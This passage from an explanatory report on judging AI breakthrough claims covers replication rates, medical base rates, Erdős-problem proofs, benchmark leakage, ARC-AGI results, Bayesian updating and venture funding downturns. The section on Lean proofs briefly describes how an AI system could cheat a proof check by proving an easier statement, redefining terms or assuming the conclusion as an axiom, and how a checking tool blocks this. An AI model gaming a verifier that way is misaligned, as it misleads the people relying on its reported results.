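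*More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared ten ways of training AI agents and found that the papers proposing them rarely reported the repeated evaluations readers need to judge small differences in results.

The field can progress quickly even with rates this low. A laboratory that tries 40 changes and keeps the five that work has a better model, and the 35 failures use up only time and computing. The audits are a reason to doubt a particular announced method, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the field as a whole is improving.

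### Audits by AI

Auditing used to take experts months, and AI systems can now do much of the work. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from papers that proposed deep-learning methods and were published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals since January 2024. For each task, they asked Claude Opus 5 to write a program that made the same predictions from the same data. Each program had to run within 30 minutes, without graphics chips or a previously trained model.

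They measured how much of the published method's advantage each program recovered:

strength = (score of the new program − score of a trivial guess) / (score of the published method − score of a trivial guess)

In a hypothetical task, always guessing the most common answer is right 50% of the time, the published method 90% and the quick program 88%. The quick program's strength is its gain over guessing divided by the published method's gain, which here is 38/40, or 95%. Across the 36 real tasks, the median strength was 95.5%, and the quick program matched or beat the published method in 12.

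Of the 36 methods, 24 (67%) did better than a program an AI could write in one attempt. The "simple" programs were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 that produced a score used a neural-network library. The instructions included the published score for most tasks, though not the test answers. The sample also includes only papers with public data, whose authors may be more careful than average. Still, a third of the methods did no better than the AI's program, which is high for journals this selective. The papers' predictions may be entirely correct even where the quick program matched them, but it is doubtful that they required a new deep-learning method.

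A more basic check is whether a paper's own code produces the numbers printed in the paper. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a test of 1,029 results from 36 machine-learning papers. Working from the released code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 72% to 74% of them, depending on which AI system checked its work. With a refined version of the released material, it reproduced 92% to 94%, so most of the failures came from the way researchers had packaged their work. A matching number is modest evidence that a result is correct, because rerunning the code also reproduces any mistake in it.

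The result of a rerun also depends heavily on who does it. *RECLAIM* (2026) gave AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of them and MiniMax-M2.7 only 10. DeepSeek succeeded on 41% of papers where it had to run existing work, 27% where it had to retrain a model and 12% where it had to rebuild the method. Papers for which an agent never produced a result counted as failures, and DeepSeek's agent used only about a quarter of its available computing time. Its overall 27% therefore mostly measures the agent rather than the papers. A forecaster who reads that "only a quarter of AI papers replicate" should check whether the testers' limitations might explain the failures.

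### Medicine's longer record

Few AI claims are old enough to have been independently tested many times, but thousands of medical claims are. *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined every original clinical study that appeared in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and was cited more than 1,000 times. Of these 49 studies, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. Ioannidis then looked for later studies that were at least as large and as well designed.

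Later research confirmed 20 of the 45 claims (44%) and contradicted seven (16%). For another seven, the treatment worked less well than the first study had suggested. Nobody had seriously tested the remaining 11. Without those, which the rules for untested claims suggest leaving out, the success rate is 20 in 34, or 59%. Later studies contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from studies without random assignment, but only nine of the 39 from randomised trials. Less-cited studies of the same kind had about the same share of refuted results.

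A newer count, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024), is more encouraging. It covered 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations each. Only 24 had been adequately retested, and 20 of those held up (83%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way because the sample is so small). Effects in the retests were about as large as in the original studies. Part of the improvement may be real, because many countries now require researchers to register a trial's plan before it begins. But part may be because the two counts used different tests of success and 91% of the newer studies were randomised trials.

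The 83% also leaves out 65 studies that nobody had adequately retested. The true rate would be 22% if none of those held up and 96% if all of them did. Rates have been lower in other branches of medicine. Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues cite a count in psychiatry in which later work confirmed 19% of highly cited findings, contradicted 19% and weakened 13%, so about 37% of the retested findings were confirmed. The equivalent figure in critical care is about 45%.

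Promising laboratory discoveries fared much worse than these studies, which were already trials in patients. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or a way of preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 had led to a randomised trial and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five were licensed for use in patients, and doctors used only one of those widely.

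Most of the discoveries never reached a trial. Of the 27 that did, 70% had at least one good result. Discoveries that had not led to a human study within 10 to 12 years rarely did so later. Discoveries moved to human studies about eight times faster when one of the authors worked in industry.

Some of this carries over to AI. Capabilities shown in a laboratory can take a long time to become products people rely on, and many never do. Loosely controlled studies overstate results in both fields.

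Medical timescales do not carry over to AI, because a drug trial takes years while outsiders can test a new AI model within days of its release. Most AI claims also come from industry, and in medicine industry involvement shortened the route to human studies. Failures are less permanent in AI than in medicine, because a later model may easily do a task that an earlier one could not. Medicine also has stronger checks on researchers, such as compulsory trial registration. In the 69 studies of SMOTE-style methods, only one team had registered its plan.

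### Sudden jumps

Some announcements claim a leap far beyond the existing trend. The best evidence on how often such leaps happen is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It covers 38 measures of technological progress, such as the length of bridges, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials become superconducting.

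The researchers measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of ordinary progress. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers listed every jump of more than ten years and counted those of 100 years or more as large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make each jump convincing, and called those that passed "robust".

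Twelve of the 38 measures (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, and another five caused robust jumps of between ten and 100 years of progress (Grace, 2020). The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sent messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress.

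The more useful figure for judging a new announcement is that about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. That is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked where jumps were likely. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they began by collecting about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. However, some of the records cover only a short period, which biases the figure downward.

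Jumps of more than ten years appeared in 13 of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships, but in only two of six measures that came close to the product's real purpose. The evidence of a jump in nuclear weapons' explosive power per dollar, for example, is weak. An AI announcement that reports a leap on one narrow test may similarly be accurate and still overstate how much more useful the system has become. In a smaller example of this problem, Zhao and colleagues found that one Transformer change made the model's error in predicting text only 2.4% worse but lowered its score on the 12 tests by 16 percentage points.

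Several famous breakthroughs did not show up as large jumps in the trend. Penicillin did not cause a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in reducing US deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the deep-learning boom, did not cause one in image recognition accuracy either, though there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. A forecaster who required a break in the trend before accepting a breakthrough would have dismissed both.

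AI Impacts' thresholds are too high for today's AI because the trend is so steep. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, ten years of ordinary progress would multiply the time horizon about 400,000-fold, which no single model will do. A sensible definition would measure jumps in AI in months ahead of the trend, but nobody has published a base rate for jumps that small.

### Counting laboratories' announcements

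Measuring how often AI laboratories' claims hold up would require listing everything they announced in some period and following each item until it succeeded or failed. Nobody appears to have published such a count. *Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, collects broken promises and inconsistent statements by major AI companies. It omits kept promises by design, so it cannot be used to calculate how often promises are kept.

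Lists of promises that people happen to remember have a milder form of the same defect. Suppose laboratories keep 60 out of 100 promises, and someone compiling a list from news reports finds 90% of the broken ones, because failures make good stories, but only 30% of the kept ones. The list then has 18 kept promises and 36 broken ones, so the success rate appears to be 33% instead of 60%. The Dongcha Beating count probably has this bias to some degree, because a large share of its entries concern Musk's promises and self-driving cars, which journalists have followed closely for years.

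Products are easier to track than claims. TMTPost's *188天就退场，大厂AI 产品正在加速洗牌*, from October 2026, reviewed four years of product launches, mergers and closures at eight Chinese AI companies. Tencent opened its assistant QClaw to the public on 20 March 2026 and announced 188 days later that it would shut it down. Users can move their data to WorkBuddy, another Tencent product. Counting the closure as a failed capability would be wrong, since companies often close working products because they have a better one or too many.

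The age of a claim also distorts the counts. Suppose a quarter of research claims will eventually fail, and testers expose half of those failures in the first year. After a year, the claims will appear to have a success rate of about 88%, when the true rate is 75%. For dated promises, the success rate can instead look too low, because some of the 89 promises that Dongcha Beating lists as unfulfilled may still come true.

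Without a direct count, a forecaster can split a breakthrough claim into two parts. The first is that the system can do what is claimed. The nearest rates for this come from retested medical findings and rerun results, and mostly run from about 60% to 83%. The second is that no earlier system could do it. The nearest rates for this come from the audits against simpler methods, in which 8% to 67% of the new methods came out ahead. Multiplying the 74% from *ReproBridge* by the 67% from Ellington and colleagues gives about 50%, assuming the two parts are independent. This is a rough starting estimate for when nothing else is known about an announcement. Neither rate comes from frontier laboratories' claims, so forecasters should readily revise the estimate when they have evidence about the particular claim.

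| Type of claim | Source | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated AI promises since 1958 | Huxiu | Met on time | 13 of 124 (10%) |
| Dated AI promises since 1958 | Huxiu | Met in full, on time or late | 18 of 124 (15%) |
| Neural recommender systems, 2015–18 | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Not beaten by simple methods | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Transformer changes, up to 2021 | Zhao and colleagues, citing Narang | Meaningful improvement in a shared setup | About 5 of more than 40 (about 12%) |
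| Transformer changes, newer set | Zhao and colleagues | Improvement at the usual threshold | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Transformer changes, newer set | Zhao and colleagues | Improvement at a strict threshold | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Deep-learning methods in leading science journals, 2024–26 | Ellington and colleagues | Better than a program an AI wrote quickly | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Numbers printed in machine-learning papers | *ReproBridge* | Released code gives the same number | 72–74% of 1,029 |
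| Highly cited medical treatments, 1990–2003 | *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* | Confirmed, among those retested | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| Highly cited medical treatments, 2004–18 | Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues | Confirmed, among those retested | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Promising laboratory discoveries, 1979–83 | *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* | At least one favourable randomised trial by 2002 | 19 of 101 (19%) |
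| Promising laboratory discoveries, 1979–83 | *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* | Licensed for patients by 2002 | 5 of 101 (5%) |
| Sudden jumps in technology | AI Impacts | A new data point is a large, robust jump | 1.4% (probably too high) |

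## Checking one claimed breakthrough

Base rates give a starting estimate of about 50% for an announcement when a forecaster knows nothing else about it. The answers to six questions about the announcement can then change that estimate substantially.

1. What exactly did the developer claim?
2. Can anyone verify the result outright, or only score it, or only judge it?
3. Could the system have seen the test or the answers beforehand?
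4. Who ran the test, with what set-up, at what cost and after how many failures?
5. Have outsiders repeated the result?
6. Does the system still do well on a newer test?

It pays to ask them in this order, because an early answer can make the later questions pointless.

### The exact claim

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them as open or solved. Bloom called the post a misrepresentation. On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. The post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's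 latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

Although this was a reversal, GPT-5 had done something useful by finding solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, and Bloom praised its literature searching. The mistake was calling the problems "unsolved". A forecaster should check separately what the system did and whether anybody had done it before.

Counts also need checking. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reported that an AI agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, each with a computer-checked proof, for a few hundred dollars apiece. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the nine in *FrontierMath Erdős*. All nine proofs were correct, but they belonged to only seven problems, because the list of 353 included parts and variants of the same problem. The agent had clearly solved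 four of the seven, less than half the number reported. The answer to another depended on what "density" meant, and two remained open because the agent had settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

### Proof, score or judgement

Some results are almost impossible to dispute, such as mathematical proofs written in Lean. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Its core program, the kernel, either accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

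An AI system could also cheat by proving an easier statement that resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems and checked every submission with Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator matches the submitted statement against a trusted copy, rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in isolation. The main remaining risk is an error in the 68 trusted statements. Contributors to a Google DeepMind library had already written 50 of them, and AI translated the other 18 into Lean for Bloom to review.

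The lack of a Lean proof is little reason to doubt a result, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

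Outside mathematicians checked the 18-page argument and wrote a companion paper. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. The combinatorialist Noga Alon believes everyone in the field had thought about this problem, so a forgotten solution of the kind GPT-5 found in 2025 was very unlikely.

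A benchmark score is weaker evidence than a proof, because the grading program may be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its benchmarks because their graders could miss correct solutions.

Expert referees can assess arguments that no program can grade, but they are slow. OpenAI made this point in *Our First Proof submissions*, about its own attempts at ten research problems from a project called First Proof. In the project's second round, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten problems whose solutions nobody had published. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing their source, and at least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. The organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system.

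Demonstrations are the hardest to assess. In May 2026 Google said a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues read the announcement closely and found that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google said no human had guided or corrected the final run, but did not define human intervention or report how many tries it took. It did not release the prompt, code or logs. Rabanser and colleagues still took the episode as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader fairly objected that, without the logs, nobody can tell whether the agents got stuck.

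*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) proposes six rules for demonstrations like this one. Developers should say what they are measuring, record every human intervention, analyse and release the logs, monitor the run as it happens, do trial runs, and report the cost. The researchers followed these rules in their own test, which asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The result is modest, but the researchers reported it clearly enough for readers to know what happened.

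### Whether the test was unseen

Benchmark leakage occurs when test questions or their answers reach a model before the test, usually through its training data. The model's score then partly measures memory. One way to look for leakage is to compare the model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not have seen.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, allows that comparison. OpenAI paid for it and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, including five of the withheld ones. The model therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI could access. Leakage should have produced the opposite pattern. With so few problems,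 the comparison cannot exclude a small leak, but it shows no sign of one.

Unsolved problems offer more protection, since there is no answer to leak. But a model's training data may still contain nearly everything needed for a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a range from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in new ways. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, with solutions that only slightly modified familiar methods. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance problem, which many mathematicians had worked on.

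The protection also ends once somebody publishes a solution. Epoch plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare models on the rest. As of 29 October 2026, none of the models it had tested had a published training cut-off later than June, and the first solution to any of the 68 problems came after that.

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without seeing the questions. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. High scores may reflect practice at that format. Using a new kind of test can solve this problem, but keeping the questions hidden does not.

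Google did not report checking whether the operating system's code was copied, although toy operating systems are common student projects and public versions are easy to find.

### Set-up, cost and failed attempts

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the test set-up. The test is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to discover by trying things. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes and runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

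On the standard set-up, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, but on the adapted one it never fell below 96.7%. The best adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. The standard set-up is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted one is closer to what customers get when they use OpenAI's own tools.

An unsuitable set-up can also make a model look worse than it is. ARC Prize scored GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. OpenAI then said that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 when run through its latest interface with two extra settings, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers may use general settings available to every customer but not tools built for the benchmark, which is a good rule for any test.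 Kang, Song and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a shared system for testing AI agents, partly because mistakes in individual testers' set-ups were common.

Selective reporting is harder to detect than a bad set-up because the failures are left out. Tao observed in 2026 that AI companies announce their successes in mathematics but not their failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. On 1 August, for example, OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" on open problems, each with a Lean proof. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had failed to solve.

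The cost was unclear too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Willison took this as the cost per problem, but the wording could also mean the total for all ten. The proofs are correct in either case, but readers could not learn from the announcement how likely the model was to solve the next problem.

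Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark provides the missing data on failures. In tests published on 1 September, they gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. At $300 each, Astra's 68 attempts would cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Counting only its two successful attempts, which cost $218 and $247, would make a solution look more than 40 times cheaper.

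Selective reporting can affect published papers as well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the developer of an AI system that writes papers can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Conference reviewing is inconsistent enough for this to work. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a poor paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten such papers has about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80). An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also says how many papers it submitted.

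### Repetition by outsiders

An AI system can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is a poor measure of what it can do. Epoch AI repeated its mathematics test with the same early version of GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
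|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model looks dependable on problems 74 and 126, the two from the official run. Its six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, so it was not repeating one memorised proof. However, an outsider who tried problem 548 or 571 only once would probably have failed, and might have concluded that OpenAI's model could not solve it. Most of the other 63 problems got two to five attempts each, and none of these attempts succeeded.

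Other people's work can confirm a general capability even if nobody repeats the original run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI developers had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The 3% score in September was for one model on a $300 budget, and within two months it was a poor guide to what AI could do with more money and newer systems.

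### A newer test

The three versions of ARC-AGI show what happens when testers replace a benchmark that models have nearly mastered. All three consist of puzzles that people can solve without special training. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in the second.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 started low and rose quickly. The best entry in a competition that ended in November 2025 scored 24%, at 20 cents a task. In December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, at $2.20 a task. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

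Scores then fell sharply on ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize lists the scores of later releases on all three versions of the benchmark.

| Release (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
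|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6, 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7, 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| GPT-6.2, 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6's results show why a newer test matters. In July it had almost mastered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its scores on the older versions were real, but they didn't prove that it could handle any unfamiliar puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 also separated models that had scored similarly on ARC-AGI-1. DeepSeek's model was four points behind GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-1 and 94 points behind on ARC-AGI-3.

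The table mixes set-ups, since GPT-6's 99.95% came from the adapted version. On the standard set-up, the best score rose from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November but does not name the set-up. So the collapse was temporary, and most of the recovery took six months. A low score on a new test shows that a skill has not carried over yet, but it is not evidence that it never will.

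Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI to work out each game. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. The median leaves out people who gave up, so it was, if anything, a demanding standard. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

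### Tasks without a clear answer

That limit applies to many of the strongest results in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that success on checkable tasks is weaker evidence than people assume of how well AI can do work such as choosing a research direction.

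Much of their evidence comes from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote. The researchers found two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS and gave each paper's main question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The findings were not yet public, so the agent could not have looked them up. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and extra money for computing. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

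The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial data. They spent less than half of their credit and finished hours early. Other AI systems that they asked to review their drafts found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same problems occurred.

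This is good evidence that the agents failed at these two projects but weak evidence about open-ended work in general. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that its lead researchers are known for scepticism about AI automating its own research. Newer models have come out since the test. Two experiments from one summer also cannot show that the gap is growing, because that would take measurements at two dates. METR's November tests showed models improving on hard-to-score work.

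Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces AI's greatest mathematical successes to problems that Erdős posed, so a person had already chosen and stated the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right statements than to prove them. A Lean proof should make a forecaster nearly certain that the theorem is true, but it should do much less to raise their confidence that AI can choose good questions.

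### Updating the estimate

Bayes' rule turns each answer into a change in probability. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Outsiders then replicate the result. If replications succeed for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a successful replication is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 0.43 × 9, or about 3.86, and the new probability is 3.86/4.86, or 79%.

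Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 such claims, 30 are true and 70 are false. Outsiders would replicate 27 of the true claims and 7 of the false ones. So 27 of the 34 replicated claims, or 79%, are true.

The table applies the same rule to other evidence. The percentages are illustrative, except for the one-in-three success rate, which comes from Epoch AI's repeated attempts at problems 548 and 571.

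| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replication | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Failed replication with a reliable test | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| One failed attempt at something the system does one time in three | 67% | 100% | 22% |
| Three failed attempts at the same thing | 30% | 100% | 11% |
| Six months of silence when anyone could test the system | 20% | 50% | 15% |
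| Silence when no outsider has access | 95% | 95% | 30% |

A replication helps only if it tests the disputed part of the claim. Repeating the October 2025 experiment would have shown GPT-5 finding the same kind of published solutions whether or not the problems had been unsolved, so the likelihood ratio was one and the estimate should not have moved. Bloom's knowledge of his own website was far better evidence than repeated runs of the experiment.

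Replications can also share a flaw. Two independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of nine, would raise the estimate from 30% to 97%. If both teams used the same leaked questions, the second success would add almost no evidence, and the estimate should stay near the 79% reached after the first.

A failed replication should count heavily against a claim that a system succeeds nearly every time, such as a company's claim that its product is reliable, but much less against a claim that a system did something once. It also matters whether the people repeating the test had the same model, budget and set-up. The successful attempt at problem 571 cost $617, so someone with a $300 limit would have run out of money first.

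How much silence matters depends on whether outsiders could have tested the claim. If a model is on sale and the claim is easy to test, months without a confirmation are a bad sign, because somebody would probably have published one. If the developer has kept the model to itself, outsiders' silence isn't evidence either way. Silence can be a good sign when false claims attract quick rebuttals, as Weil's did. If a true claim has a 50% chance of passing a month without comment and a false one has a 20% chance, a month of silence would raise the estimated probability that the claim is true from 30% to 52%.

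## How a funding downturn reaches AI research

Further progress in AI depends partly on whether laboratories can keep paying for experiments. A fall in investment affects those experiments in several ways, some much more slowly than others because companies have already built the data centres, ordered the chips or signed the contracts. The timings below are rough.

| Link | First effects | Full effect |
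|---|---|---|
| Start-ups seeking their first investors | Weeks | Several years, when their inventions would have appeared |
| Start-ups that raised money recently | When that money runs low | When they fail or shrink |
| Lenders | Weeks, for new loans | A year or more, when the unbuilt data centres would have opened |
| Laboratories' rented compute | About three months, for contracts with short notice | Years, for contracts the laboratory cannot cancel |
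| Cloud companies' capital spending | Months, for new orders | About two years |
| Staff | Months, for hiring | Years, as people change employers or fields |

### Young start-ups lose money first

Venture capitalists react quickly to a downturn, mostly by cutting back on companies they have not yet backed. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) matched records of venture deals to 2.68 million patents that American companies received between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the money in them by 39%, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed.

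The pandemic was a sharper test because that recession began so suddenly. US start-ups closed an average of 114 early-stage deals a week before March 2020 and 75 a week afterwards, a fall of 34%. Investors' caution seems to explain this better than a collapse in the start-ups' prospects. If prospects had been the cause, deals should have fallen most in the industries whose shares fell most, but the correlation across 139 industries was only 0.03. Many investors were saving cash for companies they already owned. A start-up with a sound product can therefore lose its funding because its investors have trouble elsewhere. After the dot-com crash, venture firms with heavy exposure to information technology were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology.

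Venture-backed companies hold about 3.6% of the patents in the sample. That share is 5.6% lower in recessions, a drop of only about 0.2 percentage points. The effect on quality is larger. In normal times, a venture-backed company's patent is about 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the 1% most cited, but in recessions it is about twice as likely. Early-stage companies account for the decline, and their patents also become less original and draw less on academic research.

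Investors backed less inventive newcomers during recessions, while companies that filed patents in both good times and bad did not become less inventive. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession also showed no drop in quality, probably because they could wait longer before raising more. Many AI companies that raised money in 2026 have the same protection for now.

To compare start-ups funded at different points in the investment cycle, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013) followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and checked their outcomes at the end of 2010. They called a quarter "active" if investors funded more start-ups than in the median quarter of the same period.

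| | Funded in active quarters | Funded in quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding, for those that went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Multiplying the rows gives a rough comparison of active and quiet quarters. About 21 start-ups from each active quarter went public, with about 140 early patents between them, compared with about 12 start-ups and 67 patents from each quiet quarter. Quiet quarters produced about half as many patents from companies that later went public, and those patents received about a third fewer citations each.

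Venture funding may fall because there are fewer good ideas to fund. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with how inventive start-ups will be two years later. But pension funds and university endowments often invest in buyout and venture funds together, so the two tend to raise money at the same time. The pattern was stronger in this test, which suggests that plentiful money itself leads investors to take bigger risks.

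A wave of AI start-up failures would be weak evidence that the boom had funded bad ideas. The more serious loss would be the unusual ideas that nobody funds afterwards. That loss would take years to notice, since the start-ups that went public were about six years old when they did.

These studies apply less well to frontier laboratories. The laboratories are late-stage companies, whose deals held up in recessions, but they depend on the size of a few very large rounds. The amount invested in late-stage deals appeared to fall in recessions, though too irregularly for Howell and colleagues to rule out chance. Patents also measure AI research badly because laboratories keep many of their methods secret. The laboratories' own accounts are a better guide.

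### Which laboratories need new money

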